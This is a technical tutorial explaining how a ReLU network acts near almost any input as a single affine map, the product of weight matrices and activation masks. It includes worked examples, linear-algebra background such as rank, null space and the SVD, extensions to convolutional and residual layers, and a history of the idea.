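# ReLU networks as input-dependent matrices: local linearity, rank, and row and column spaces

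## What does a ReLU layer do, and which facts from linear algebra are needed?

A feedforward neural network turns a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, into another list, such as one score for each possible label. It works in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix and adds a vector, and every layer except the last then applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result. A popular choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative numbers with zero.

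Near almost every input, a ReLU network of any depth computes the same thing as multiplying the input by one matrix and adding a constant vector. The matrix may be different for different inputs. Researchers study this matrix to find out what the network responds to around a particular input, and this takes fairly little linear algebra.

### Layers, weights and scores

Write $x$ for the input vector and set $h_0 = x$. A network with $L$ layers computes, for $\ell = 1, \dots, L-1$,

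$$z_\ell = W_\ell h_{\ell-1} + b_\ell, \qquad h_\ell = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_\ell),$$

and then the output $f(x) = W_L h_{L-1} + b_L$. The entries of the weight matrix $W_\ell$ are the weights, and the entries of $b_\ell$ are the biases. Training adjusts both. Each row of $W_\ell$, together with its bias, belongs to one unit (or neuron) of the layer. The number that enters a unit's ReLU is its pre-activation, and the number that comes out is its activation. The layers with a ReLU are the hidden layers; the output layer has none.

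MIT's textbook chapter *The Construction of Deep Neural Networks* gives a small example with three input measurements, four hidden units and one output whose sign separates dogs from cats. The first layer has a 4×3 matrix (12 weights) and 4 biases, and the output layer adds 4 more weights. A classifier with more than two classes usually has one output per class. These raw outputs are called logits, and the network predicts the class with the largest one. Many classifiers then convert the logits into probabilities, but that conversion is a smooth curved function, so the exact matrix description applies only up to the logits.

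Convolutional networks, the usual design for images, fit the same scheme. A convolution applies the same small set of weights at every position of the image, which is equivalent to multiplying by a large matrix with many zeros and repeated entries.

### ReLU as a mask

For a single number $z$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. Its graph is flat at zero for negative $z$ and rises with slope 1 for positive $z$. Earlier networks mostly used smooth S-shaped functions such as the hyperbolic tangent. Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011) reported in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* that ReLU networks performed as well as hyperbolic-tangent networks or better, although the sudden change of slope at zero had seemed likely to make training unstable.

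Applied to a vector, ReLU acts on each entry separately. Take $z = (2, -3, 0.5)$. The result is $(2, 0, 0.5)$, and a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros produces the same result:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ -3 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix is the mask, $D$. Its $i$-th diagonal entry is 1 if unit $i$ is active ($z_i > 0$) and 0 otherwise, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = D(z)\,z$ for every vector $z$. The mask depends on $z$; for example, $z = (-1, 4, 1)$ gives a mask with diagonal $(0, 1, 1)$. For vectors with $m$ entries, there are $2^m$ possible masks, one for each combination of active and inactive units.

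When a pre-activation is exactly zero, its mask entry can be either 0 or 1, because the entry multiplies zero and the output is the same. Heinecke and Hwang (2019), in *Deep Representation with ReLU Neural Networks*, use 0, while *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) uses 1. The choice matters only when computing a derivative at that point.

ReLU is not a linear function, even though it can be written as a matrix product. A linear function must preserve sums, but $\mathrm{ReLU}(1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-1) = 1$, whereas $\mathrm{ReLU}(1 + (-1)) = 0$. The two results differ because $1$ and $-1$ have different masks. Among vectors that share a mask, ReLU is linear because it multiplies them all by the same matrix.

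### Linear, affine and piecewise linear

A linear map has the form $x \mapsto Ax$ for some matrix $A$, and sends zero to zero. An affine map has the form $x \mapsto Ax + b$; it is a linear map plus a constant offset. In one dimension, $3x$ is linear and $3x + 2$ is affine. The offset drops out of any comparison between two inputs:

$$\bigl(A(x + \delta) + b\bigr) - (Ax + b) = A\delta.$$

So $A$ alone determines how the output changes when the input changes by $\delta$, though the output itself still depends on $b$.

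Affine maps have a second convenient property, which is that stacking them gives nothing new. Two layers without a ReLU between them compute

$$W_2(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2 = (W_2 W_1)\,x + (W_2 b_1 + b_2),$$

which is again a single affine map, as the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning points out when it explains why networks need a nonlinear function at all. A hundred such layers would be no more expressive than one. The ReLUs prevent this collapse over the input space as a whole. They do not prevent it at a single input, where each ReLU is just multiplication by a mask.

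Every ReLU network without biases satisfies $f(\lambda x) = \lambda f(x)$ for any $\lambda \ge 0$, as stated in *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* (2026). For example, doubling the brightness of an image doubles every logit. Removing the biases still does not make the network linear, because the equation can fail for negative $\lambda$, and $f(x + y)$ need not equal $f(x) + f(y)$.

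A function is piecewise linear if its input space divides into finitely many flat-sided pieces and the function is affine on each of them. (The literature says "linear" here even though the pieces have offsets.) For a drawing in one dimension, take a network with two hidden units,

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1).$$

The graph is zero for $x \le 0$. At $x = 0$ the first unit becomes active, and the graph rises with slope $1$ until it reaches height $1$ at $x = 1$. There the second unit becomes active and adds slope $-2$, so the graph then falls with slope $-1$, crossing the axis at $x = 2$. The three pieces are $0$, $x$ and $2 - x$. They join continuously, and every bend occurs where some unit's pre-activation is zero.

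With two inputs, the graph becomes a surface of flat facets joined along creases, and with more inputs it has the same structure in more dimensions. Every ReLU network computes a continuous piecewise linear function with finitely many pieces. Conversely, Arora and colleagues proved in 2018 that ReLU networks can compute every such function. The theorem appears in the University of Notre Dame's course notes *Theory of Neural Networks* (2024).

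### The Jacobian

For a function with several inputs and outputs, the role of the slope falls to the Jacobian. This is the matrix $J$ whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the partial derivative $\partial f_i / \partial x_j$, the rate at which output $i$ changes as input $j$ moves and the other inputs stay put. A row of the Jacobian collects everything that affects one output. A column collects everything that one input affects. For a small step $\delta$,

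$$f(x + \delta) \approx f(x) + J(x)\,\delta.$$

For a curved function, this formula is only an approximation. The slope of $x^2$ at $x = 1$ is 2, so the formula gives 1.2 after a step of 0.1, while the true value is 1.21. For an affine map $Ax + b$, the Jacobian is $A$ everywhere and the formula is exact for steps of any size. For a piecewise linear function, the formula is exact as long as the step stays within one linear piece. In the two-unit example, the slope at $x = 0.5$ is 1, which gives the correct value $f(0.8) = 0.8$. It also gives $f(1.5) = 1.5$, but the true value is 0.5 because the step crosses the bend at $x = 1$.

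The Jacobian of the ReLU step is the mask, since ReLU has slope 1 for active units and slope 0 for the others. The chain rule multiplies the Jacobians of successive steps, so the Jacobian of a whole network is a product of weight matrices and masks. ReLU has no derivative at zero, so the chain rule needs an input at which no pre-activation is exactly zero. *LipBaB* (2021), which presents a method for bounding how fast a ReLU network's output can change, states this condition explicitly. The condition is sufficient for the network to be differentiable at that input, but not necessary. For example, the network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ equals $x$ for every $x$, so it has slope 1 at zero even though both pre-activations are zero there.

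### Rank, row space, null space and column space

Suppose now that some matrix $A$ turns input changes into output changes. Strang (1993), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Linear Algebra*, an expository article, works through a very small case:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A\begin{pmatrix} \delta_1 \\ \delta_2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \delta_1 + 2\delta_2 \\ 3(\delta_1 + 2\delta_2) \end{pmatrix}.$$

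There are two inputs and two outputs, but both outputs depend on the same quantity, $\delta_1 + 2\delta_2$, and the second is always three times the first.

The column space of a matrix $A$ is the set of all output changes it can produce. It is called the column space because $A\delta$ is a weighted sum of the columns of $A$, with the entries of $\delta$ as weights. Here both columns are multiples of $(1, 3)$, so the column space is the line through the origin and $(1, 3)$, and no input change can raise the first output without also changing the second.

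The null space is the set of input changes $\delta$ that the matrix $A$ sends to zero. In the example, these are the changes with $\delta_1 + 2\delta_2 = 0$, which form the line through $(2, -1)$, so raising the first input by 2 and lowering the second by 1 leaves both outputs unchanged. The row space is the set of all weighted sums of the rows, which here is the line through $(1, 2)$. It is perpendicular to the null space because each entry of $A\delta$ is the dot product of one row with $\delta$, so $A\delta = 0$ exactly when $\delta$ is perpendicular to every row.

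Any input change therefore splits in exactly one way into a row-space part and a null-space part, and only the row-space part affects the output. The change $(1, 0)$ splits into $(0.2, 0.4)$ and $(0.8, -0.4)$. The matrix sends the first part to $(1, 3)$ and the second to zero. In this example, changing either input alone changes the output, and only combined changes proportional to $(0.8, -0.4)$ have no effect, so the row space can't be read as a list of the inputs that matter.

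The rank is the dimension of the column space, the number of independent ways in which the output can move. It always equals the dimension of the row space. MIT's *Six Great Theorems of Linear Algebra*, a one-page summary, lists this fact along with the rule that the rank plus the dimension of the null space equals the number of columns, which is the number of inputs. The example has two inputs, rank 1 and a one-dimensional null space, and $1 + 1 = 2$. A matrix that takes 784 pixels to 10 logits has rank at most 10, so its null space has at least 774 dimensions, whatever its weights are.

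These facts also apply to a mask, since it is a matrix. The mask with diagonal $(1, 0, 1)$ has rank 2, the number of active units, and its null space is the coordinate axis of the inactive unit.

### The singular value decomposition

Rank and the associated spaces describe which changes get through a matrix. They leave out how strongly. The singular value decomposition, or SVD, supplies both. It writes any matrix as

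$$A = U S V^{\mathsf T},$$

where the columns $v_1, v_2, \dots$ of $V$ are perpendicular input directions of length 1, the columns $u_1, u_2, \dots$ of $U$ are perpendicular output directions of length 1, and $S$ is zero except for the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$ on its diagonal. The superscript $\mathsf T$ marks the transpose, which swaps rows and columns. Each input direction has its own gain and its own output direction:

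$$A v_i = \sigma_i u_i.$$

The product $A\delta$ is a weighted sum of the $u_i$, where the weight on each $u_i$ is $\sigma_i$ times the component of $\delta$ along $v_i$.

For Strang's matrix the decomposition is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 6 \end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{10}}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \\ 3 & -1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} \sqrt{50} & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \frac{1}{\sqrt{5}}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

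A step of length 1 along $(1, 2)$ produces an output step along $(1, 3)$ of length $\sqrt{50} \approx 7.07$, and no step of length 1 produces a longer one. A step along $(2, -1)$ has gain zero, so the circle of all steps of length 1 maps to a line segment. If both gains were positive, the circle would map to an ellipse with half-axes $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$.

The $v_i$ with positive gain form a basis of the row space, the remaining $v_i$ a basis of the null space, and the $u_i$ with positive gain a basis of the column space. The rank is the number of positive singular values, so a small change in the matrix can change it. For example, changing the 6 in the matrix to 6.1 raises the rank from 1 to 2, although the new second gain is only about 0.014, compared with about 7.16 for the first. People who work with measured matrices therefore often prefer an effective rank, which counts only the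 singular values large enough to matter in practice.

The signs of the singular vectors in a computed SVD are arbitrary, because reversing both $v_i$ and $u_i$ leaves the product unchanged. A singular direction plotted as an image may therefore appear as its negative. The singular values are ratios of Euclidean lengths, so they depend on the units of the inputs. Recording one input in centimetres instead of metres changes the singular values, and usually the singular directions, but not the rank.

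An SVD fully describes how a linear map acts on every input. No comparable analysis exists for a whole deep network, and *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) calls going through its affine pieces one at a time "wildly impractical" because there are far too many. Analyzing only the piece that contains a given input is a much smaller problem, and all the tools above apply to its matrix.

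## Why does a ReLU network act as one matrix near almost every input?

We can find the matrix for a given input by running the network on that input, noting which units are active, and replacing every ReLU with its mask. This leaves a chain of matrix multiplications and additions, which combine into one affine map. The same map also gives the network's output for nearby inputs, because a small enough change to the input leaves the masks unchanged.

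### A worked network

Take a network with three inputs, a hidden layer of three units, a hidden layer of two units, and two outputs:

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},\quad b_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ -1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix},\quad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & -2 & 1 \end{pmatrix},\quad b_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

$$W_3 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix},\quad b_3 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

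At $x = (2, 1, 1)$ the pre-activations of the first layer are $z_1 = (1, 2, -1) + (0, -1, 0) = (1, 1, -1)$. Two units are active, so the mask $D_1$ has diagonal $(1, 1, 0)$ and the layer's output is $h_1 = (1, 1, 0)$. The next layer has $z_2 = (2, -1)$, so $D_2$ has diagonal $(1, 0)$ and $h_2 = (2, 0)$. The output is

$$f(x) = W_3 h_2 + b_3 = (2, 4) + (0, 1) = (2, 5).$$

Now keep the two masks and multiply the matrices together, starting from the input side. $D_1$ deletes the third row of $W_1$, and then

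$$W_2 D_1 W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 1 & -3 & -2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

$D_2$ deletes the second of these rows. $W_3$ turns the surviving row into two output rows, one equal to it and one twice as large:

$$A_x = W_3 D_2 W_2 D_1 W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 2 & 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The middle column is zero even though the second input feeds both active units of the first layer. Its weight is $-1$ in one unit and $1$ in the other. The only active unit of the next layer adds their outputs, so the second input's contributions cancel.

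Multiplying gives $A_x x = (3, 6)$, which is not yet the output. The biases account for the difference. The $-1$ in $b_1$ belongs to an active unit, so it survives $D_1$. $W_2$ then turns $(0, -1, 0)$ into $(-1, 2)$, $D_2$ cuts that to $(-1, 0)$, and $W_3$ produces $(-1, -2)$. Adding $b_3$ gives $b_x = (-1, -1)$, and indeed

$$A_x x + b_x = (3, 6) + (-1, -1) = (2, 5).$$

### The product formula

The same calculation works for any number of layers. At the input $x$, each hidden layer computes $h_\ell = D_\ell(W_\ell h_{\ell-1} + b_\ell)$. Substituting one layer into the next gives

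$$h_1 = D_1 W_1 x + D_1 b_1,$$

$$h_2 = D_2 W_2 D_1 W_1 x + D_2 W_2 D_1 b_1 + D_2 b_2.$$

Every further hidden layer multiplies everything so far by $D_\ell W_\ell$ and adds one new term, $D_\ell b_\ell$. After the output layer, the result is $f(x) = A_x x + b_x$, with local matrix

$$A_x = W_L D_{L-1} W_{L-1} \cdots D_1 W_1$$

and local bias

$$b_x = b_L + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L-1} W_L D_{L-1} W_{L-1} \cdots D_{\ell+1} W_{\ell+1}\, D_\ell b_\ell.$$

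Each term of the sum carries the biases of one layer through the active units above it to the output. (For $\ell = L-1$, the term is just $W_L D_{L-1} b_{L-1}$.)

The biases don't appear in the formula for $A_x$, but they affect it by helping determine which units are active. If the middle entry of $b_1$ in the worked network were $-3$ instead of $-1$, the second unit would be inactive at the same $x$. Both units of the next layer would be active, and the local matrix would have rows $(2, -2, 0)$ and $(1, -1, 0)$.

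### Why small steps leave the masks alone

So far, we know only that $A_x$ and $b_x$ reproduce the output at $x$. For them to describe the network near $x$, the masks have to stay the same when $x$ moves a little.

Every pre-activation is a continuous function of the input, since the network builds it from multiplications, additions and ReLUs. A pre-activation that is positive at $x$ therefore stays positive in some ball around $x$, and one that is negative stays negative. The network has finitely many units, so the smallest of their balls works for all of them. Every mask is constant inside that ball, so the network equals the affine map $A_x x' + b_x$ for every $x'$ in it.

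Adding $\delta = (0.2, 0.1, 0.1)$ to $x$ in the worked network changes the pre-activations to $(1.1, 1.2, -1.1)$ in the first hidden layer and $(2.3, -1.3)$ in the second, with the same signs as before. The output changes from $(2, 5)$ to $(2.3, 5.6)$, a difference of exactly $A_x\delta = (0.3, 0.6)$. Because the network is affine on a whole ball around $x$, $A_x$ is its Jacobian at $x$. Behrmann, Dittmer and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks*, rely on the Jacobian giving the exact change in output within such a ball.

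The argument fails if a pre-activation is exactly zero and changes sign there. At $(1, 1, 0.5)$ the first unit of the worked network has pre-activation $1 - 1 = 0$. Raising the first input slightly makes that unit active, and the local matrix is the $A_x$ found above. Lowering it slightly makes the unit inactive, and the local matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both matrices, combined with the offset $(-1, -1)$, give the correct output $(0.5, 2)$ at the point. They give different outputs at some nearby points, and the network has no Jacobian at the original point.

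In a region where the masks of the earlier layers are constant, each pre-activation is an affine function of $x$, so any zeros it has there form either a flat slice with no volume or the entire region. The slices are the walls, and an input drawn at random from a continuous distribution has probability zero of landing on one.

When a pre-activation is zero throughout a region, the choice of mask entry doesn't affect the local matrix there. At $(0, 1, -1)$, all three first-layer pre-activations of the worked network are $-1$, so the layer outputs the zero vector. Since $b_2 = 0$, both pre-activations in the next layer are then zero, there and at every nearby input. Their mask entries multiply rows of zeros, so whether those entries are 0 or 1, the local matrix is zero and the output is $b_3 = (0, 1)$ throughout that region.

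### Convolution, batch normalization, skip connections and max-pooling

Besides weight matrices and ReLUs, practical image networks contain other parts, most of which are either already affine or become affine once the input determines some choice.

A convolution needs no new treatment. Sliding the filter $(1, -1)$ along four inputs, for example, is multiplication by

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

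This matrix takes the place of $W_\ell$ in the product. Average pooling, which replaces each small window of an image with its mean, is also multiplication by a fixed matrix.

Batch normalization rescales the pre-activations. During training it uses the mean and variance of the current batch of examples, so the output for one image depends on the other images in the batch. In evaluation mode, the network uses stored values $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ instead, and the step becomes

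$$z \mapsto \gamma\,\frac{z - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}} + \beta,$$

where training has set $\gamma$ and $\beta$, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Everything here except $z$ is now a fixed number. If $\gamma = 3$, $\mu = 2$, $\beta = 1$ and the square root is 2, the step is $1.5z - 2$. Scaling one row of the weight matrix by 1.5 and adjusting its bias does the same thing, so the normalization can be absorbed into $W_\ell$ and $b_\ell$.

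A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output. With a ReLU on the main branch,

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + D_\ell(W_\ell h_{\ell-1} + b_\ell) = (I + D_\ell W_\ell)\,h_{\ell-1} + D_\ell b_\ell,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, so the factor $D_\ell W_\ell$ in the product becomes $I + D_\ell W_\ell$. (Multiplying out several such factors gives a sum over routes through the network.) This changes what an inactive layer does. In a plain network, one layer with no active units makes the whole local matrix zero, as happened at $(0, 1, -1)$. With the skip connection, the factor is $I$ and the signal passes unchanged. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *Mad Max*, derive the corresponding formula for residual networks, a widely used family built from skip connections. They cite empirical evidence that the local matrix of a plain convolutional network shrinks towards zero as layers are added,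 and argue that the extra term in each factor stabilizes the product.

Max-pooling keeps the largest value in each window. Applied to $(3, 7, 2, 5)$ with windows of two, it gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 7 \\ 2 \\ 5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 7 \\ 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The max-pooling matrix has a single 1 in each row, at the position of the largest entry in the corresponding window. Like a mask, it depends on the input, and it stays the same under small changes unless two entries tie for the maximum. The activation pattern of a network with max pooling must therefore include the position of each window's maximum as well as which units are active. Ties can occur over whole regions of inputs when the ReLU has set every value in a window to zero. Which entry is chosen then makes no difference, because any choice selects a row of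 zeros.

Writing $C_\ell$ for the convolution matrices and $P_\ell$ for the pooling matrices, Balestriero and Baraniuk's formula for a standard convolutional classifier has the local matrix

$$A_x = W_L\,(P_{L-1} D_{L-1} C_{L-1}) \cdots (P_1 D_1 C_1).$$

### Two ways to absorb the offset

At an input $x$, a ReLU network with biases multiplies $x$ by a matrix and adds $b_x$, so the common description of it as "a matrix applied to the input" is slightly wrong. There are two standard ways to make the description true.

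One is to append a 1 to the input and put the local bias in an extra column. For the worked network,

$$\begin{pmatrix} A_x & b_x \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} x \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 & -1 \\ 2 & 0 & 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \\ 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The trick works layer by layer too. Replace each hidden layer's weights by

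$$\widetilde W_\ell = \begin{pmatrix} W_\ell & b_\ell \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the output weights by $(W_L \;\; b_L)$. The added unit always has the value 1, which a ReLU leaves alone, and it supplies the biases of the next layer. Any ReLU network is in this sense a network without biases on a slightly longer input. It is only bookkeeping, though. The network computes the same function as before, and since the appended 1 never varies, the extra column plays no part in how the output responds to the real inputs.

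The other way is to build the network without biases. Every term of $b_x$ contains a bias, so the local bias is then zero and $f(x) = A_x x$. In batch normalization, the subtracted mean and $\beta$ act as additive constants, so they must also be removed. Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019) train image denoisers this way in *Robust and Interpretable Blind Image Denoising via Bias-Free Convolutional Neural Networks*, removing the additive constants from the normalization as well.

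The scaling rule for bias-free networks, $f(cx) = c f(x)$ for $c \ge 0$, takes only a few lines to prove. Take $c > 0$ and suppose that $h_{\ell-1}(cx) = c\,h_{\ell-1}(x)$, which is certainly true for the input itself. The next pre-activation at $cx$ is

$$W_\ell\, h_{\ell-1}(cx) = c\,W_\ell\, h_{\ell-1}(x) = c\,z_\ell(x).$$

Multiplying by a positive number $c$ changes no signs, so the mask is the same at $cx$ as at $x$, and $h_\ell(cx) = D_\ell\, c\,z_\ell(x) = c\,h_\ell(x)$. The same argument applies to each hidden layer in turn, and $W_L$ is linear, so the network's output is also multiplied by $c$. For $c = 0$, the input and output are both zero. Mohan and colleagues point out that the property also holds with skip connections, whether the network adds the two branches or concatenates them.

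The scaling property alone gives $f(x) = A_x x$ wherever $f$ has a Jacobian. Differentiating both sides of $f(cx) = c f(x)$ with respect to $c$ and setting $c = 1$ gives the Jacobian at $x$ times $x$ on the left and $f(x)$ on the right. Scaling $x$ by a positive constant also leaves the masks unchanged, so the local matrix is the same at every positive multiple of $x$. The one special case is $x = 0$, where every pre-activation is zero.

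Deleting the biases from the worked network does not change the masks at $(2, 1, 1)$, and the output becomes $(3, 6)$, which is $A_x x$. Doubling the input then doubles the output to $(6, 12)$. With the biases, doubling the input gives $(5, 11)$, whereas twice the original output is $(4, 10)$.

Removing the biases restricts what a network can compute. With a single input, a bias-free ReLU network has one slope for positive inputs and one for negative inputs, so its graph can't rise and then fall on the positive side. Mohan and colleagues argue that scaling is a desirable property for a denoiser, since a rescaled image is still an image. They also call a bias-free network "strictly linear", which is true only in the sense that the output is an input-dependent matrix times the input.

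### Why matching one output is not enough

The equation $f(x) = A_x x$ can give the impression that it pins down $A_x$. It doesn't come close. For any nonzero $x$ and any output $y$, the matrix

$$M = \frac{y\,x^{\mathsf T}}{|x|^2}$$

satisfies $Mx = y$, because $x^{\mathsf T} x = |x|^2$. Anyone can write it down from the input and the output without knowing anything about the network. For the worked network with its biases, at $x = (2, 1, 1)$ and $y = (2, 5)$,

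$$M = \frac{1}{6}\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 & 2 \\ 10 & 5 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix reproduces the output exactly. If the second input rises from 1 to 1.1, the network's output stays at $(2, 5)$, as the zero column in $A_x$ implies, but $M$ gives about $(2.03, 5.08)$.

Many matrices map $x$ to the output $y$ without being the network's local matrix. If $M$ maps $x$ to $y$, so does $M$ plus any matrix whose rows are all perpendicular to $x$. For a classifier with 784 pixels and 10 logits, $M$ has 7,840 entries, and $Mx = y$ imposes only 10 equations on them. If an offset is allowed, any matrix $B$ of the right size reproduces the output with the offset $y - Bx$.

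$A_x$ and $b_x$ are the only matrix and vector for which $A_x x' + b_x = f(x')$ for every $x'$ near $x$. Suppose that $Ax' + b$ and $A'x' + b'$ both equal $f(x')$ for every such $x'$. Changing coordinate $j$ of $x$ by a small nonzero $t$ changes the output by $t$ times column $j$ of $A$, and also by $t$ times column $j$ of $A'$, so the two columns are equal. This holds for every coordinate, so $A = A'$, and then $b = b'$.

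The pair $(A_x, b_x)$ therefore depends on the function, not on the particular weights that compute it. For example, doubling the weights and bias of the second hidden unit in the worked network and halving its outgoing weights changes that unit's activation at $x$ from 1 to 2 but leaves $A_x$ and $b_x$ the same. Glorot and colleagues had already noted that such rescalings leave a ReLU network's function unchanged. Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, makes a general case for local matrices on this basis. If two networks compute the same function near an input, and the input avoids the walls of both, they have the same local matrix there, even if their architectures differ and their hidden activations aren't comparable. This invariance doesn't make the matrix more useful for every task. In that paper's test of detectors for manipulated images on one small classifier,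 ordinary hidden activations did better in five of six comparisons.

Armenta arranges the information a little differently, multiplying each column of $A_x$ by the corresponding input coordinate and appending $b_x$. For the worked network, that gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 1 & -1 \\ 4 & 0 & 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose rows sum to the outputs 2 and 5. The arrangement loses a column of $A_x$ wherever an input coordinate is zero, as it is for every black pixel of an image if black has the value 0.

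In a ReLU network, the same product of matrices reproduces the output and gives the Jacobian. Reproducing the output requires the ratio of each activation to its pre-activation, while computing the Jacobian requires the slope of the activation function at each pre-activation. For ReLU, both are 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one. For most other activation functions, the ratio and the slope differ.

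### Where the idea comes from

In 2011, Glorot and colleagues described in words how the input determines the set of active units, and how the output is a linear function of the input until the input changes enough to alter that set. They credited Nair and Hinton (2010) with viewing a ReLU network as an exponential number of linear models that share parameters.

Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014) wrote out the product of weights and masks for a single hidden unit in an appendix to *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, a paper mainly about counting the affine pieces. They did not write out the bias, noting only that it "can be similarly computed". They wanted to see what units deep inside a network respond to. A first-layer unit has one set of weights, which can be displayed as an image. A deeper unit has a different effective set for each activation pattern below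 it, so they computed these sets for a data set of face images, grouped them into four clusters per unit, and displayed the clusters. For one third-layer unit, they constructed three different inputs that each produced an activation of exactly 2.5, and concluded that the unit responded to a wide-open mouth and open eyes and ignored features such as eyebrows. They judged this from a few pictures, and for the cluster displays they had picked the units whose effective weights varied most.

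Wang, Mohamed and colleagues (2016) applied the construction to the network's full output in *Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with the Extended Data Jacobian Matrix*. They wrote a ReLU network without biases as one linear system per data point and showed that each system's matrix equals the network's Jacobian at that point. They then took the row for one output from each of these matrices and stacked the rows into a tall matrix, the extended data Jacobian matrix. If the network were linear, all the rows would be identical and the tall matrix would have only one positive singular value. Its singular values therefore measure how much the local matrix varies between inputs, not the rank of any one local matrix. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, a score based on the larger singular values rose from 5.99 for networks with one layer to 21.40 for networks with four, while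 accuracy rose much less, from 53.94% to 56.34%.

Balestriero and Baraniuk connected ReLU networks to splines, the piecewise functions that engineers and statisticians use to approximate curves. Affine splines are piecewise linear functions, and fitting one usually means choosing the partition of its domain as well as the slopes. If the spline is the maximum of several affine functions, there is no need to choose the partition separately, because which function is largest at each point determines it. A single ReLU unit, for example, is the maximum of the two affine functions $0$ and $w^{\mathsf T} x + b$. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) gives an accessible account of this construction.

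A maximum of affine functions is always convex, so its graph never bends downwards. Whole networks usually aren't convex, because negative weights flip some of the bends, as the weight $-2$ does in $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$. Balestriero and Baraniuk therefore treat each layer as a collection of maxima and the network as a composition of layers, which is still an affine spline. They interpret each row of $A_x$ as a template for one class, assembled for the input $x$, and the logit as the dot product of template and input plus an offset. The formula supports this interpretation, but whether a row looks like a recognizable template depends on the trained weights.

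The product formula has since become widely used. In 2018, Behrmann and colleagues took it from Wang and colleagues and included the biases. *A Unified Matrix-Spectral Framework for Stability and Interpretability in Deep Learning* (Katende, 2026) introduces it as a standard representation and uses slopes in place of masks so that it also covers other activation functions. The spline version also remains in use. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026), for example, reviews it in an appendix.

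## How is the local matrix computed and decomposed?

The local matrix of the worked network took a few lines of arithmetic, but in a large trained network the factors of $A_x = W_L D_{L-1} W_{L-1} \cdots D_1 W_1$ can be too big to write down, so people rarely multiply them out. They usually have software compute the matrix one row or column at a time, or compute only its products with a few chosen vectors.

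### Rows, columns and cost

Multiplying the matrices from the output side or from the input side gives the same product but takes different amounts of computation. Take a classifier with 784 pixels, 10 logits and hidden layers of 1,000 units. If we start from the output side, every intermediate product has 10 rows, and multiplying by one hidden-to-hidden weight matrix takes 10 million scalar multiplications. If we start from the input side, every intermediate product has 784 columns, and the same step takes 784 million.

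Explicit multiplication is even less practical for convolutions. A first layer that turns a 224×224 colour image into 64 feature maps of the same size corresponds to a matrix with about 480 billion entries, nearly all of them zero. Software applies the filters directly instead of building this matrix.

Automatic differentiation works the same way. It applies the chain rule to the program that computes the network, and each pass computes the product of $A_x$ with one vector. Reverse mode starts with a row vector $u^{\mathsf T}$ at the output and multiplies it by the factors from left to right, which gives $u^{\mathsf T} A_x$. If $u$ has a single 1 in position $i$, the result is row $i$. For the first output of the worked network at $x = (2, 1, 1)$, the backward pass is

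$$(1, 0) \xrightarrow{W_3} (1, 1) \xrightarrow{D_2} (1, 0) \xrightarrow{W_2} (1, 1, 0) \xrightarrow{D_1} (1, 1, 0) \xrightarrow{W_1} (1, 0, 1).$$

Forward mode starts with an input direction $v$ and applies the factors in the order in which the network uses them, which gives $A_x v$. With a single 1 in position $j$, the result is column $j$. For the second input,

$$(0, 1, 0) \xrightarrow{W_1} (-1, 1, 0) \xrightarrow{D_1} (-1, 1, 0) \xrightarrow{W_2} (0, -3) \xrightarrow{D_2} (0, 0) \xrightarrow{W_3} (0, 0).$$

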